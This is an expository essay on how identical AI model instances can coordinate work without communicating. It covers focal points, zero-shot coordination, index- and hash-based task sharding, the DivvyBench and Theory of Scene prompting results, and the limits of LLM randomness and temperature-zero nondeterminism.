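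The rule works because the players' squares are in different places. If both squares were in the same place, every disk would be equally close to both players. Two instances with the same prompt have this problem. They can't use a rule like "whoever is on the left takes the top bug" because neither instance is on the left.

### How an accident becomes a precedent

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied how players can coordinate in a repeated game without an agreed convention. In their theory, players must treat options alike if nothing distinguishes them, and players in the same position must use the same strategy. They can still choose at random, and the results can create new differences.

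Suppose two players want to pull the same lever in every round, and they have two levers with no labels. Each player starts by pulling one at random. If they pull the same lever, they can return to it in every later round. That lever is now a *precedent*, a focal point that the players' own history has created. If they pull different levers, their history doesn't single out either lever, because one player has pulled each. They will fail to match again if both stay or both switch, so they have to choose at random again.

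Matching is easier with three levers than with two. If the players pull different levers in the first round, exactly one lever remains that neither has pulled. Both can pull it in the second round, so they match by then at the latest. Crawford and Haller show that precedents are so valuable that players sometimes do best by risking an inferior option early in the hope of creating one.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play a similar game with five equal levers and ten rounds. Each player saw the levers under its own random numbering, so "pull lever 1" could not serve as a focal point. Two copies of GPT-5.2 matched in 7.2 rounds on average, and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast in 6.1. The researchers also had models write programs to play the game. In a program by DeepSeek V3.2, each player copies its partner's last lever after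 a miss, so two players running it swap levers and miss again.

In a divergence task, a chance difference between the players is useful. Suppose two instances must use different machines every hour, and nothing distinguishes the machines or the instances. They may pick the same machine at first, but once their random choices differ, each can keep its own machine, as in Musical Chairs.

The early collisions matter little if the game is long. In *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers show that making patient players all use the same strategy hardly limits the payoffs they can reach. They predict that people will favour strategies that are simple and waste nothing, and their experiments support much of this theory.

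### Two good conventions that clash

Two instances that chose different machines in the first hour can use that precedent by keeping the same machines, but they could also swap every hour. Both conventions keep the instances apart, and neither singles out a particular machine or instance. But if one instance keeps its machine and the other swaps, they collide. Over the first two hours, instances succeed 1.25 times on average if they share a convention and 0.75 times if their conventions clash.

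Machine-learning researchers face this problem when they train agents separately and then pair them without further practice, a test they call *zero-shot coordination*. An agent that learns a game by playing with itself can pick up arbitrary habits that a new partner doesn't share. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced a training method that discourages such habits by randomly relabelling the partner's view of the game. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write its objective as

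$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies, *J* is their expected score, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged.

Muglich and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers. Nine are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9, but the two players score only if they pull the same lever. If a player always pulls a particular 1-point lever, relabelling makes its partner equally likely to pull any of the nine, so they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Relabelling never moves the 0.9-point lever, because no other lever has that value. Players trained with other-play therefore both learn to pull it.

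The two-bug game has no equivalent of that lever. Even if the instances have numbers and learn that 1 takes A and 2 takes B, relabelling the bugs for one of them makes them choose the same bug half the time. Every other strategy also scores exactly one half. To do better, the instances need numbers and some difference between the bugs that they both recognise, such as their order in a shared list. The designer decides which differences count, because the original method needs a list of symmetries supplied by hand. A later method, *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), learns the symmetries and includes equivalences that go beyond relabelling.

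Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formalize this setting as the *label-free coordination problem* in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Players can agree in advance on a learning algorithm but not on labels for actions and observations. They show that other-play isn't optimal for this problem because it has no consistent way to choose between conventions that score equally well but are incompatible, such as keeping and swapping. They add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the extended method is optimal. However, zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they conclude that the label-free problem doesn't capture its purpose.

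Agents trained this way often clash. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, agents trained with other-play averaged 23.9 when playing with themselves, but only 15.3 with agents from other training runs. Muglich and colleagues raised the second figure to 16.1 by building some of the game's symmetries into the agents' networks.

Arbitrary tie-breaking is less of a problem for copies of one trained model, because if the model always breaks a tie in the same way, all its copies do too. Similarly, UDT1.1's copies can share an alphabetical rule for choosing between mappings.

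### Tests that reward matching

Aharon and colleagues tested what stands out to more than 20 language models, using 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Depending on the version of the instructions, the model had to simply pick an option, guess what a partner would pick, or coordinate with a partner on the same option. The researchers ran each question 90 times per model, with the options in three random orders.

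They measured agreement with the *coordination index*, the probability that two players drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If *n* players choose among *m* options, and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, then

$$CI = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if ten players split 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 over five options, the index is (30 + 2)/90, or 0.36. Multiplying by the number of options gives the normalised index, here 1.78. It is about 1 when a large group chooses evenly at random, and equals *m* when everyone agrees. The average normalised scores for people and for two families of models were:

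| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Each model column pools large models from one family. Aharon and colleagues also combined seven models from three families. The mixed group was competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions when the goal was to match. Models from a single family agreed more than the mixed group did.

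These tests reward matching, so a high score is good only for convergence tasks. In a divergence task, the coordination index is the probability of a collision. The "pick" rows are the most worrying for such tasks, because the models bunched together even though nobody had asked them to match. People who simply picked an option spread out almost as evenly as random draws would, probably because their tastes differ. On the question about prizes, two people would collide 29% of the time and two models 56%, compared with 20% for uniformly random choice.

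Prompts that improve matching would make collisions more common. When prompted to choose as a person from Nottingham would, the models nearly always chose Saturday night out of five times of the week, so two of them would match about 95% of the time.

Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning didn't clearly improve matching and sometimes made it worse. The model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in the list, even though the order was random. This habit could lead two instances that see different orders to choose different options, but only by luck. Models also found focal points that few people would think of. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly guessed that a partner would choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

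### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

Hayler and colleagues tested whether models do better when they know their partner is a copy. In their main game, Cat & Dog, Alice sees an animal behind a wall and Bob guesses whether it is a cat or a dog. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light for Bob to see, leave it off, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also quit for a small reward. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes if both players use the same one. Without an agreed code, the safe plan is to remove the wall and earn 5 points.

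Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points and scored zero or less in 53% of games. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 points and scored zero or less in 9%. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat", so its copies understood each other. Each model had described its own code as the natural one, but when Gemini played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob, GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog.

Performance got worse when the researchers then added a line to the prompt saying that the partner was an identical instance in a different role, even though a model with a stable idea of the natural code could now have used it safely and earned 10. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time. Now it did so only about 5% of the time, and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so guessing earns him nothing on average.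 Knowing that a partner is a copy helps only if the model would make the same choice each time. This task was also easier than dividing work between instances that have nothing to distinguish them, because the copies had different roles and needed to agree on a code.

Reasoning effort had mixed effects here. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because it more often relied on a shared code that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 improved, removing the wall 74% of the time at high effort and never at low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely removed it at any setting.

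Hayler and colleagues also wrote a short check for agents to apply before acting. The check rules out any plan that relies on a code the agent could replace with an equivalent one, or on roles that two interchangeable players could swap. With this check in the prompt, both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 removed the wall every time and earned 5. Across nine games, the check reduced Grok's failures in six and GPT-5.2's in five.

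The check can also stop agents from setting useful precedents. In a ten-round game like Cat & Dog, the players can learn a code from earlier rounds. Without the check, Grok averaged 96 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, both took the safe option in every round and scored 50.

Another game, Brittle Bridge, requires the players to take different roles. Two agents start on the same side of a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. They lose 1,000 points for a collapse and 1 point for each turn, so one agent should go ahead while the other holds back. With the check, Grok's copies no longer made the bridge collapse, but the share of games they failed, by collapse or by taking too long, rose from 14% to 30% because each copy waited for the other to go first. The check rules out any fixed choice of leader because the players could swap roles.

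Even when the agents differ in some way, they may use that difference in opposite ways. In Narrow Tunnel, two agents travelling in opposite directions must pass a point with room for only one. GPT-5.2 wrote a program in which the agent heading right goes first, while in Claude Opus 4.5's program that agent waits. If these programs are paired, either both agents try to enter or both wait. Programs that Opus 4.5 wrote in separate runs also got stuck in two of three pairings, although each worked when it controlled both agents.

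The programs for Brittle Bridge broke the tie in several ways. DeepSeek V3.2 proposed comparing the agents' past moves and making the one whose record comes first alphabetically the leader, but this can't separate agents that have acted alike. Grok's program always made player 0 the leader. GPT-5.2's had the agents wait for random times until only one stepped onto the bridge. When each program controlled both agents, Grok's lost 9 points on average and GPT-5.2's lost about 13. But when paired with other models' programs, Grok's failed 19% of the time and GPT-5.2's failed 8%.

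## What does a unique label add?

Grok's rule for the bridge, that player 0 always leads, breaks the tie at once if the players have different numbers and both follow the rule. Numbers can also divide a whole list of tasks. Put the tasks in an order that every instance can work out for itself, such as alphabetical order, and number their positions from 0. Then number the *N* instances from 0 to *N* − 1. Each instance takes every task whose position leaves the instance's own number as the remainder when divided by *N*. If *t*ⱼ is the task at position *j*, the share of instance *i* is

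$$S_i = \{\,t_j : j \bmod N = i\,\}$$

Ten tasks, A to J, divide among three instances like this:

| | Positions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Instance 0** | 0, 3, 6, 9 | A, D, G, J |
| **Instance 1** | 1, 4, 7 | B, E, H |
| **Instance 2** | 2, 5, 8 | C, F, I |

Each task's position leaves exactly one remainder, so every task has exactly one owner. The instances need no messages or random draws, and their shares differ by at most one task. In the two-bug game, instance 0 takes A and instance 1 takes B, which is one of the two winning mappings in Dai's game.

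Software testers have long divided work in this way. Wan (2008), in *proposal*, a message to users of Google's C++ testing framework, gives the example of five tests and three machines. Every machine runs the same program, with settings for the total number of machines (3) and its own index (0, 1 or 2). Under the remainder rule, machine 0 would run the first and fourth tests, but Wan left the exact rule open. According to cargo-mutants' *Sharding*, the manual of a tool that checks a program's tests by planting small faults, machines can either use remainders or each take a block of consecutive faults. Remainders tend to make the machines finish at about the same time, while blocks can make each machine faster because it works on related versions of the code. Blocks may also suit AI instances if neighbouring bugs on the list are in the same file, since two instances editing one file can overwrite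 each other's changes.

### When the division fails

The remainder rule assumes that the labels are unique, that every instance knows *N* and has the same ordered list, and that every instance runs. Here is what happens to the ten tasks when one of these assumptions is false:

| Problem | Tasks with two owners | Tasks with no owner at work |
|---|---|---|
| **The third instance is also numbered 1** | B, E, H | C, F, I |
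| **Instance 2 thinks there are four instances** | G | F, I |
| **Instance 0's list lacks A, which is already done** | B, E, H | D, G, J |
| **Instance 1 crashes at the start** | none | B, E, H |

Because A is missing from instance 0's list, every later task moves up one place, and instance 0 takes exactly the tasks that belong to instance 1. Neither instance can detect this, because each sees only its own list. This is why cargo-mutants warns that all machines must use the same arguments and the same total, or the results will be meaningless.

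A random order works as long as every instance uses the same one. NVIDIA's *Sharding and Shuffling*, which covers software for loading datasets, requires programs that divide a dataset to shuffle it with the same seed first. Although a shared seed makes unlabelled instances collide every time, labelled instances need one when they shuffle so that they all split the same order.

The program that launches the instances usually assigns the labels, though a shared counter can also do it. On Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, the central controller automatically sets an index for each worker, as Kubernetes' *Indexed Job for Parallel Processing with Static Work Assignment* explains. According to Kubernetes' *Documentation for Indexed completion mode*, a job is complete only when one worker has succeeded for every index, so the controller can also detect a missing worker.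 In rare cases, two workers can start with the same index, so it is safer to design tasks that can run twice without harm.

Instances with equal numbers of tasks can still have unequal amounts of work. In Android Open Source Project's *Test sharding*, machines in different places each build the same full list of tests and run their own part, with no information about one another. Some finish much later than others because nobody can predict how long each test will take. An instance that finishes early could start on the next instance's share, so that the work gets done even if the next instance has crashed. If it hasn't crashed, the early finisher may repeat finished work.

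### Letting a hash pick the owner

A *hash function* turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. An instance can hash each task's name, divide the result by *N*, and take the task if the remainder equals the instance's own number. The owner then depends on the task's name and not on its place in the list, so if instance 0's list lacks A, every other task keeps its owner. *Partitioning test runs in CI*, the guide to another testing tool, nextest, presents this stability as the main benefit of hashing.

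Assigning tasks by hash can produce uneven shares, especially when there are few tasks. If a hash spreads ten tasks over three instances as random draws would, the shares are as equal as possible (4, 3 and 3) only 21% of the time. About 5% of the time, at least one instance gets nothing. Still, no task is ever assigned to two instances. If each instance instead hashed its own number to pick a task, two instances could pick the same one, and such collisions would be about as common as if they had chosen at random.

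Sandholm and Lee (2015), in *Notes on Cloud computing principles*, point out that hashing with remainders gives almost every item a new owner when the number of instances changes. When three instances become four, for example, only about one task in four stays where it was. Consistent hashing fixes this by hashing both the tasks and the instances to points on a ring. Each task belongs to the first instance clockwise from it, so adding or removing one instance moves only about one task in *N*, where *N* is the number of instances.

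Rendezvous hashing gives the same protection without a ring. Every instance computes a score for each instance-task pair, and the instance with the highest score for a task owns it. Suppose instances 0, 1 and 2 score 41, 87 and 60 on task A. Instance 1 takes it. If a fourth instance joins, A moves only if the newcomer scores above 87. If instance 1 leaves, the others all have to know that it has left. A then goes to instance 2, and no task moves between the remaining instances.

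A harder version of the problem gives each instance exactly one task while the sets of instances and tasks keep changing. *Memoryless Worker-Task Assignment with Polylogarithmic Switching Cost* (2020) hashes both workers and tasks into bins. In each bin containing both, the lowest-numbered worker takes the lowest-numbered task. One pass can leave some workers without a task, but the paper proves that the full algorithm, with randomly chosen hash functions, very probably gives every worker a task for every possible input. The hash functions then stay fixed, so a small change in the input only slightly changes who does what.

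### DivvyBench and Theory of Scene

Ordinary programs apply a rule like these exactly, but a language model has to find the rule in its prompt or work one out, and its copies have to arrive at the same one. Yuan and colleagues tested this with DivvyBench, in which two instances have ten steps to take eight targets. The targets are coloured balls on a table, areas of a survey grid or places to search in an apartment. At each step, an instance chooses a target or waits. In the table version, only one instance should take a light ball, but a heavy ball needs both.

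The eight balls are all light in divergence episodes, all heavy in convergence episodes, and evenly split in mixed episodes. The pair succeeds only if it takes all eight. The prompt gives each instance a role, Leader or Follower, and states that the two reason in the same way and differ only in role.

Yuan and colleagues compared seven prompting methods on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In ReAct, each instance takes the most useful action it can see. In a second method, from Aharon and colleagues, each instance is told to pick the option that stands out, and a third adds Hayler and colleagues' check against arbitrary conventions. Three more use *theory of mind*, which here means predicting the other agent. In the classic version, an instance predicts the other agent's next action and chooses the best reply. In ProAgent, it infers the other agent's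 intention, and in Hypothetical Minds, it forms and tests guesses about the other agent's strategy.

The seventh method, *Theory of Scene*, doesn't ask for a prediction. It has each instance work out one division of labour for the whole team and then take its own part. The instance fills in several fields in order:

1. It describes the current state of the task.
2. It decides whether the agents' work overlaps or whether their roles already divide it.
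3. It classifies each target as joint (all must act together), exclusive (only one may act) or sequential (the work passes from one agent to the next).
4. It plans for the team. For joint targets, everyone takes the first in a standard order. For exclusive targets, each agent takes its share of that order according to its role. For sequential work, each takes the stage that its role owns.
5. It copies one legal action from the list it was given.

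In one mixed episode, both instances began by choosing the red ball, the first heavy one on the list. When only light balls remained, the Leader took orange and the Follower took purple, the first two in order. This is the remainder rule for two instances, except that the prompt doesn't specify which role goes with which position, so the instances have to work that out.

Each method played 150 episodes of each kind at a temperature of 0.7. The success rates were:

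| | Divergence | Convergence | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ReAct** | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| **Option that stands out** | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| **Check against conventions** | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
| **Classic theory of mind** | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| **ProAgent** | 68.7% | 72.0% | 34.7% | 58.4% |
| **Hypothetical Minds** | 66.0% | 62.0% | 47.3% | 58.4% |
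| **Theory of Scene** | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Agents that predict each other have the problem we would expect from decision theory. After the first step of a divergence episode, where the two instances needed to choose different balls, the classic version predicted the other instance's choice correctly only about 30% of the time, although it could see that instance's past moves. It was right more than 90% of the time in convergence episodes, where both instances would have chosen the same ball anyway.

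A pair that ignored its roles and drew evenly at random from the remaining targets would finish about 98% of divergence episodes, wasting 1.7 steps on average. It would seldom finish in the minimum of four steps, but ten steps leave room for six collisions. If it also took the first heavy ball whenever one was left, it would finish about 95% of mixed episodes. Even a Leader that collected every light ball alone, while the Follower waited, would need only eight steps. So on this benchmark a label adds little to the success rate that ideal random draws could reach, though it can save steps. The six other prompts scored far below the random pair because the two instances' choices were still too similar.

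Part of Theory of Scene's advantage comes from the content of its prompt. When Yuan and colleagues removed the field that classifies targets, success fell to 83% in divergence episodes, 76% in convergence episodes and 18% in mixed ones. Removing the field about overlapping work made almost no difference on DivvyBench, where the role line still distinguished the instances. When the researchers added the text of both fields to classic theory of mind, its success rose to 89% in divergence episodes and 79% in mixed ones but fell to 69% in convergence episodes. The instances had the right rule, but they still acted on separate predictions, which didn't always agree.

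### A label needs a rule that uses it

To find out how much the label itself contributes, Yuan and colleagues kept the Theory of Scene prompt and changed only how it described the two instances. They used identical descriptions, the index labels A0 and A1, or the roles Leader and Follower. The success rates in divergence episodes were:

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
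| **Identical descriptions** | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| **Index** | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| **Leader and Follower** | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

With identical descriptions at temperature 0, the pair finished one episode in 150, much as Angluin's theorem would suggest. Raising the temperature helped only a little, and the completion rate stayed far below the 98% that random draws would give. Convergence episodes needed no label, and the pair finished all of them in every version.

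An index and a role each carry one bit of information, enough to tell two instances apart. Roles worked better at temperature 0, but the difference disappeared with sampling switched on. The advantage at temperature 0 may arise because "Leader" suggests who gets the first target more clearly than "A0" does. However, the standard prompt gives each instance its number as well as its role, so the role names may be adding to the index instead of replacing it.

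In a separate test with the coloured balls at temperature 0, pairs given a plain prompt with no rule finished no divergence episodes, with or without the same roles. The word "Leader" identifies an instance but doesn't specify which balls belong to it, so both instances reached for the same prominent ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. At the same temperature, a rule alone scored 0.7%, and a rule combined with roles scored 100%.

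A developer can supply the missing rule in one sentence. In the two-bug game, for example, the developer could add "instance 1 takes the first bug on the list and instance 2 takes the second" to the line of the prompt that gives each instance its number. The instances then don't have to reason their way to the same convention.

### When the instances see different lists

Such a sentence still relies on both instances having the same list. When Yuan and colleagues reversed one instance's list, the two instances worked from opposite ends, so ReAct finished nearly all divergence episodes but no convergence episodes. With eight light balls, each instance can take four before they meet. A heavy ball needs both instances, so they lift nothing when they reach for different ones.

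The other five baseline prompts also failed at this. With one list reversed, they all finished fewer than 5% of convergence episodes. When the second list was in a different scrambled order, the best of the six finished 20%.

With one list reversed, Theory of Scene still finished 99% of divergence episodes, 93% of convergence episodes and 83% of mixed ones, largely by finding an order that didn't depend on the list. The prompt had warned the instances that their lists might be in different orders. On the table, where the balls weren't listed alphabetically, the instances followed the given order in 94% of decisions when the lists matched, but sorted the colours by name in 62% when one list was reversed.

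The remaining failures show that instances can disagree about which "standard order" to use. Most disagreements came at the first step, and the instances could recover in later steps because both could see that a step had been wasted. A group that acts only once can't recover this way, so its developer would do better to sort the list before sending it or to name the order in the prompt.

### How far apart the choices must be

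If instances share one distribution over *K* targets, two of them can choose differently with probability at most 1 − 1/*K*. A label can give them different distributions, and a second bound by Yuan and colleagues relates success to how different those are. Let *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ be the probabilities with which the two instances choose target *k*. The *total variation distance* between the distributions is

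$$\delta = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min(p_k, q_k)$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no target in common. The chances that the instances choose different targets or the same one are then limited by

$$P_{\text{differ}} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\delta)^2}{K}, \qquad P_{\text{same}} \le 1-\delta$$

The instances draw independently, so they choose the same target with probability Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ. Each product is at most the smaller of its two factors, and those smaller factors add up to 1 − δ, which proves the bound on the right. For the other bound, each product is at least the square of its smaller factor. The sum of the squares of *K* numbers that total 1 − δ is smallest when the numbers are all equal, so it is at least (1 − δ)²/*K*. In a larger team, the closest pair of distributions limits divergence, and the furthest pair limits convergence.

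When δ is 0, the bound on divergence remains 1 − 1/*K*. Certain success requires δ = 1 in a divergence task and δ = 0 in a convergence task. The label therefore has to change an instance's choice completely when the task is to diverge and have no effect when the task is to converge.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that in the two-bug game one instance takes A 90% of the time and the other takes it 10% of the time. Then δ is 0.8 and the upper bound on their success rate is 98%, but they succeed only 82% of the time. In the convergence version of the game, the bound is 20% and they match 18% of the time. Two instances with identical distributions can also fail to match if those distributions are spread over many targets.

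Yuan and colleagues estimated the distance at the first step of DivvyBench, when the instances have no history to react to. In divergence episodes, it was 0.78 for Theory of Scene, 0.48 for the check against conventions, the best baseline, and 0.31 for ReAct. In convergence episodes, it was 0 for Theory of Scene and at most 0.10 for every other method. Theory of Scene's distributions still overlapped by 0.22 in divergence episodes, where they should have been separate, so the two instances could collide on up to 22% of first steps.

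### Other models and other games

Theory of Scene also worked on three other models, averaging 98% on Qwen3.5-9B and almost 100% on GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-26B. The baselines varied much more. ReAct finished 41% of divergence episodes on the main model and 93% on GPT-OSS-20B, so a plain prompt that happens to separate copies of one model may not separate copies of another. Theory of Scene still succeeded at least 98% of the time when the main model worked with Gemma-4-26B or Qwen3.5-9B. In Hayler and colleagues' games, programs by different models had clashed because each followed its own convention, whereas here both models had a prompt that described most of the convention.

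All four models have between 9 and 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the researchers switched off the main model's extended reasoning. Larger models might need less help to find a rule. DivvyBench also makes the rule easy to apply, because every ball carries its type and the prompt explains how to treat each type. In a real code base, an instance would first have to judge whether two bugs were separate tasks.

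Yuan and colleagues designed DivvyBench themselves, but they also tested their prompt on two existing games after removing communication between players. One was Overcooked, in which a Chef and an Assistant share a kitchen. Averaged across difficulty levels, agents using Theory of Scene delivered 67% more dishes than agents using ReAct, while those using classic theory of mind delivered 41% more. When the researchers gave the theory-of-mind agents the same text about roles and kinds of task, that figure rose to 66%, so in this game the instructions seem to matter more than whether agents predict each other.

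In the other game, GovSim, five agents share a pool of 100 units. Whatever they leave each round doubles, up to a maximum of 100, so they can take 50 units every round indefinitely, or 10 each. Labels don't help here, because every agent should take the same amount. They would help with 100 agents, where the fair share is half a unit but agents can only take whole units. Half the agents would have to take one unit and the other half none, and they could decide who takes one by, for example, whether their label is odd or even.

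With five agents, Theory of Scene kept the pool from collapsing for 85% of the rounds on average, compared with 32% for classic theory of mind. But in longer runs of the version about a shared pasture, half of the pools had collapsed by round 12. In most rounds, the agents correctly divided among themselves the 50 units they could safely take. Then, in a single round, they divided the whole pool instead and took nearly all of it.

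## Can language models randomize when they need to?

In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the two unlabelled instances kept choosing the same targets, even when both sampled their output at random. The formulas for ideal random choice assume that an instance can choose each option with any given probability, and language models are bad at this.

### Models asked for a random choice

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions, including a biased coin with a 70% chance of giving 1. For each distribution, every model answered 1,000 separate requests for a single number. Ten models failed a statistical test on all 15 distributions, and Llama 4 Scout passed only on the coin. Six models missed the coin's 70% target by about as much as they would have by always answering 1.

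The models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, and the best, GPT-4o, passed on 40% of the distributions. A model writing them all in one response can choose later numbers to balance the earlier ones. Instances that each answer once can't do this, because none has access to the others' answers.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports a test that resembles dividing work. The prompt told a model to pick one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability for each. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked server C 70% of the time, server B 30% of the time, and the other two almost never. Two copies would therefore pick the same server 58% of the time, compared with 25% if they chose evenly among the four. Zhao and colleagues found a more extreme case when they asked for descriptions of people wearing coats, with seven colours appearing equally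 often. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, so two copies would pick the same colour about 92% of the time.

Some of this bias seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When asked for a random digit, the version of OLMo 3 trained to reason picks 3 with a probability of 69%, and two copies would pick the same digit 51% of the time. Two copies of the raw version would match 11% of the time, close to the ideal 10%.

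The order of the options also affects which one a model picks. In the same paper, models tended to pick "up" from the list "left, right, up, down, fire", but favoured "left" and "right" when the list began with "up" and "down". Two instances with the same prompt see the same order, so this bias pushes them towards the same option.

Random orders are harder still for models to produce, which is a problem for instances that need to search a list without coordinating. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 random-choice problems. A model passed a problem if a statistical test couldn't distinguish 100 of its answers from true random draws. On the problems that asked for a random order of a short list, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B passed 37%. Across all the problems, the best model passed 33%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B,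 the main model in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, passed only 3%, which fits how often its unlabelled instances collided.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't fix the bias

A higher temperature flattens the distribution, but it doesn't move it towards the probabilities the task calls for. Suppose a model should write A or B with equal probability, but it gives A 90% and B 10%, and 50,000 other tokens each have a score 20 points below A's. At a temperature of 1, these other tokens together come up about once in 10,000 draws. At a temperature of 2, A is still three times as likely as B, and 63% of draws produce neither. A developer can block the other tokens, but the split between A and B stays at 75–25.

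*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports that answers still failed the statistical tests at temperatures up to 10, and many no longer contained a number in the requested format. Zhao and colleagues tested two models at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. With separate requests, only one combination of model, distribution and temperature passed.

Higher temperatures help some models. In Abaskohi and colleagues' tests, Nemotron 3 Super passed about 5% of problems at a temperature of 0.1 and about 40% at 1.2. Reasoning before answering helped less, and it made almost no difference for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which considered a wide range of numbers in its reasoning but then usually gave the same one as its answer.

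### Variation at temperature zero

Two instances with the same prompt can write different text even at temperature 0, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

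A model server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects how it splits up the sums used to compute token scores, which can change how they round. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason answers vary at temperature 0. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the same request can get slightly different token scores at different times. If two tokens are almost tied for the top score, a rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and the texts diverge from there.

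Caching can have a similar effect. Servers often store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another request starts the same way. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), this changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which can change the answer even if each request runs alone.

Two instances can't rely on variation between runs at temperature 0 to break a tie. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, but all were identical for the first 102 tokens. If the answer had been a single letter, all 1,000 runs would have agreed. Two identical requests sent at the same moment may also land in the same batch, where their arithmetic may match exactly.

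The server's operator can also remove the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for SGLang, a program for serving models, that makes results independent of the batch. A request with a fixed seed then gives the same output every time, even at temperatures above 0. The mode slows the server by about a third on average. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown from such modes may be why operators mostly use them for debugging and verification.

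### Four instances and a target of one third

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested groups of four instances on a task in which each instance decides, without communicating, whether to participate. The group's goal is to minimize the loss (*f* − *q*)², where *f* is the fraction of the group that participates and *q* is the target fraction, which was 1/3. The prompt didn't include the size of the group or an instruction to choose randomly.

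Suppose each of *n* instances participates independently with probability *p*. The expected loss is then the variance of *f* plus the square of its average error:

$$L = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p-q)^2$$

With four instances and *p* = *q* = 1/3, the second term is zero and the loss is (2/9)/4 = 1/18, or 0.056. Now suppose that all four always make the same choice, but still participate a third of the time. A third of the time *f* is 1 and the loss is 4/9. The rest of the time *f* is 0 and the loss is 1/9. The average is

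$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{4}{9}+\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{9}=\frac{2}{9}\approx 0.222$$

This is four times the loss for independent draws, although each instance participates as often as before. The loss would be lower, at 0.111, if no instance ever participated. With agreed roles, exactly one instance could participate every time, and the loss would be 0.007.

The experiment varied one line of the prompt and ran 64 groups for each version. A group is unanimous if all four instances participate or all four hold back.

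| | GPT-6 Sol, loss | GPT-6 Sol, unanimous | Gemini 3.8 Flash, loss | Gemini 3.8 Flash, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No identifier** | 0.067 | 39% | 0.111 | 100% |
| **A private identifier each** | 0.041 | 13% | 0.047 | 20% |
| **A private random number each** | 0.051 | 20% | 0.051 | 20% |
| **One shared identifier** | 0.211 | 91% | 0.192 | 88% |
| **Time-stamped identifiers** | 0.385 | 78% | 0.368 | 73% |
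| **Ideal independent draws** | 0.056 | 21% | 0.056 | 21% |

The identifiers were random codes of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, so each code can be read as a number in base 16. Both models mostly acted as if they divided that number by the largest possible one and participated if the result was below 1/3. For example, an instance whose code starts with 382e participates because its number is about 0.22 of the maximum, while one whose code starts with b482, about 0.71 of the maximum, does not.

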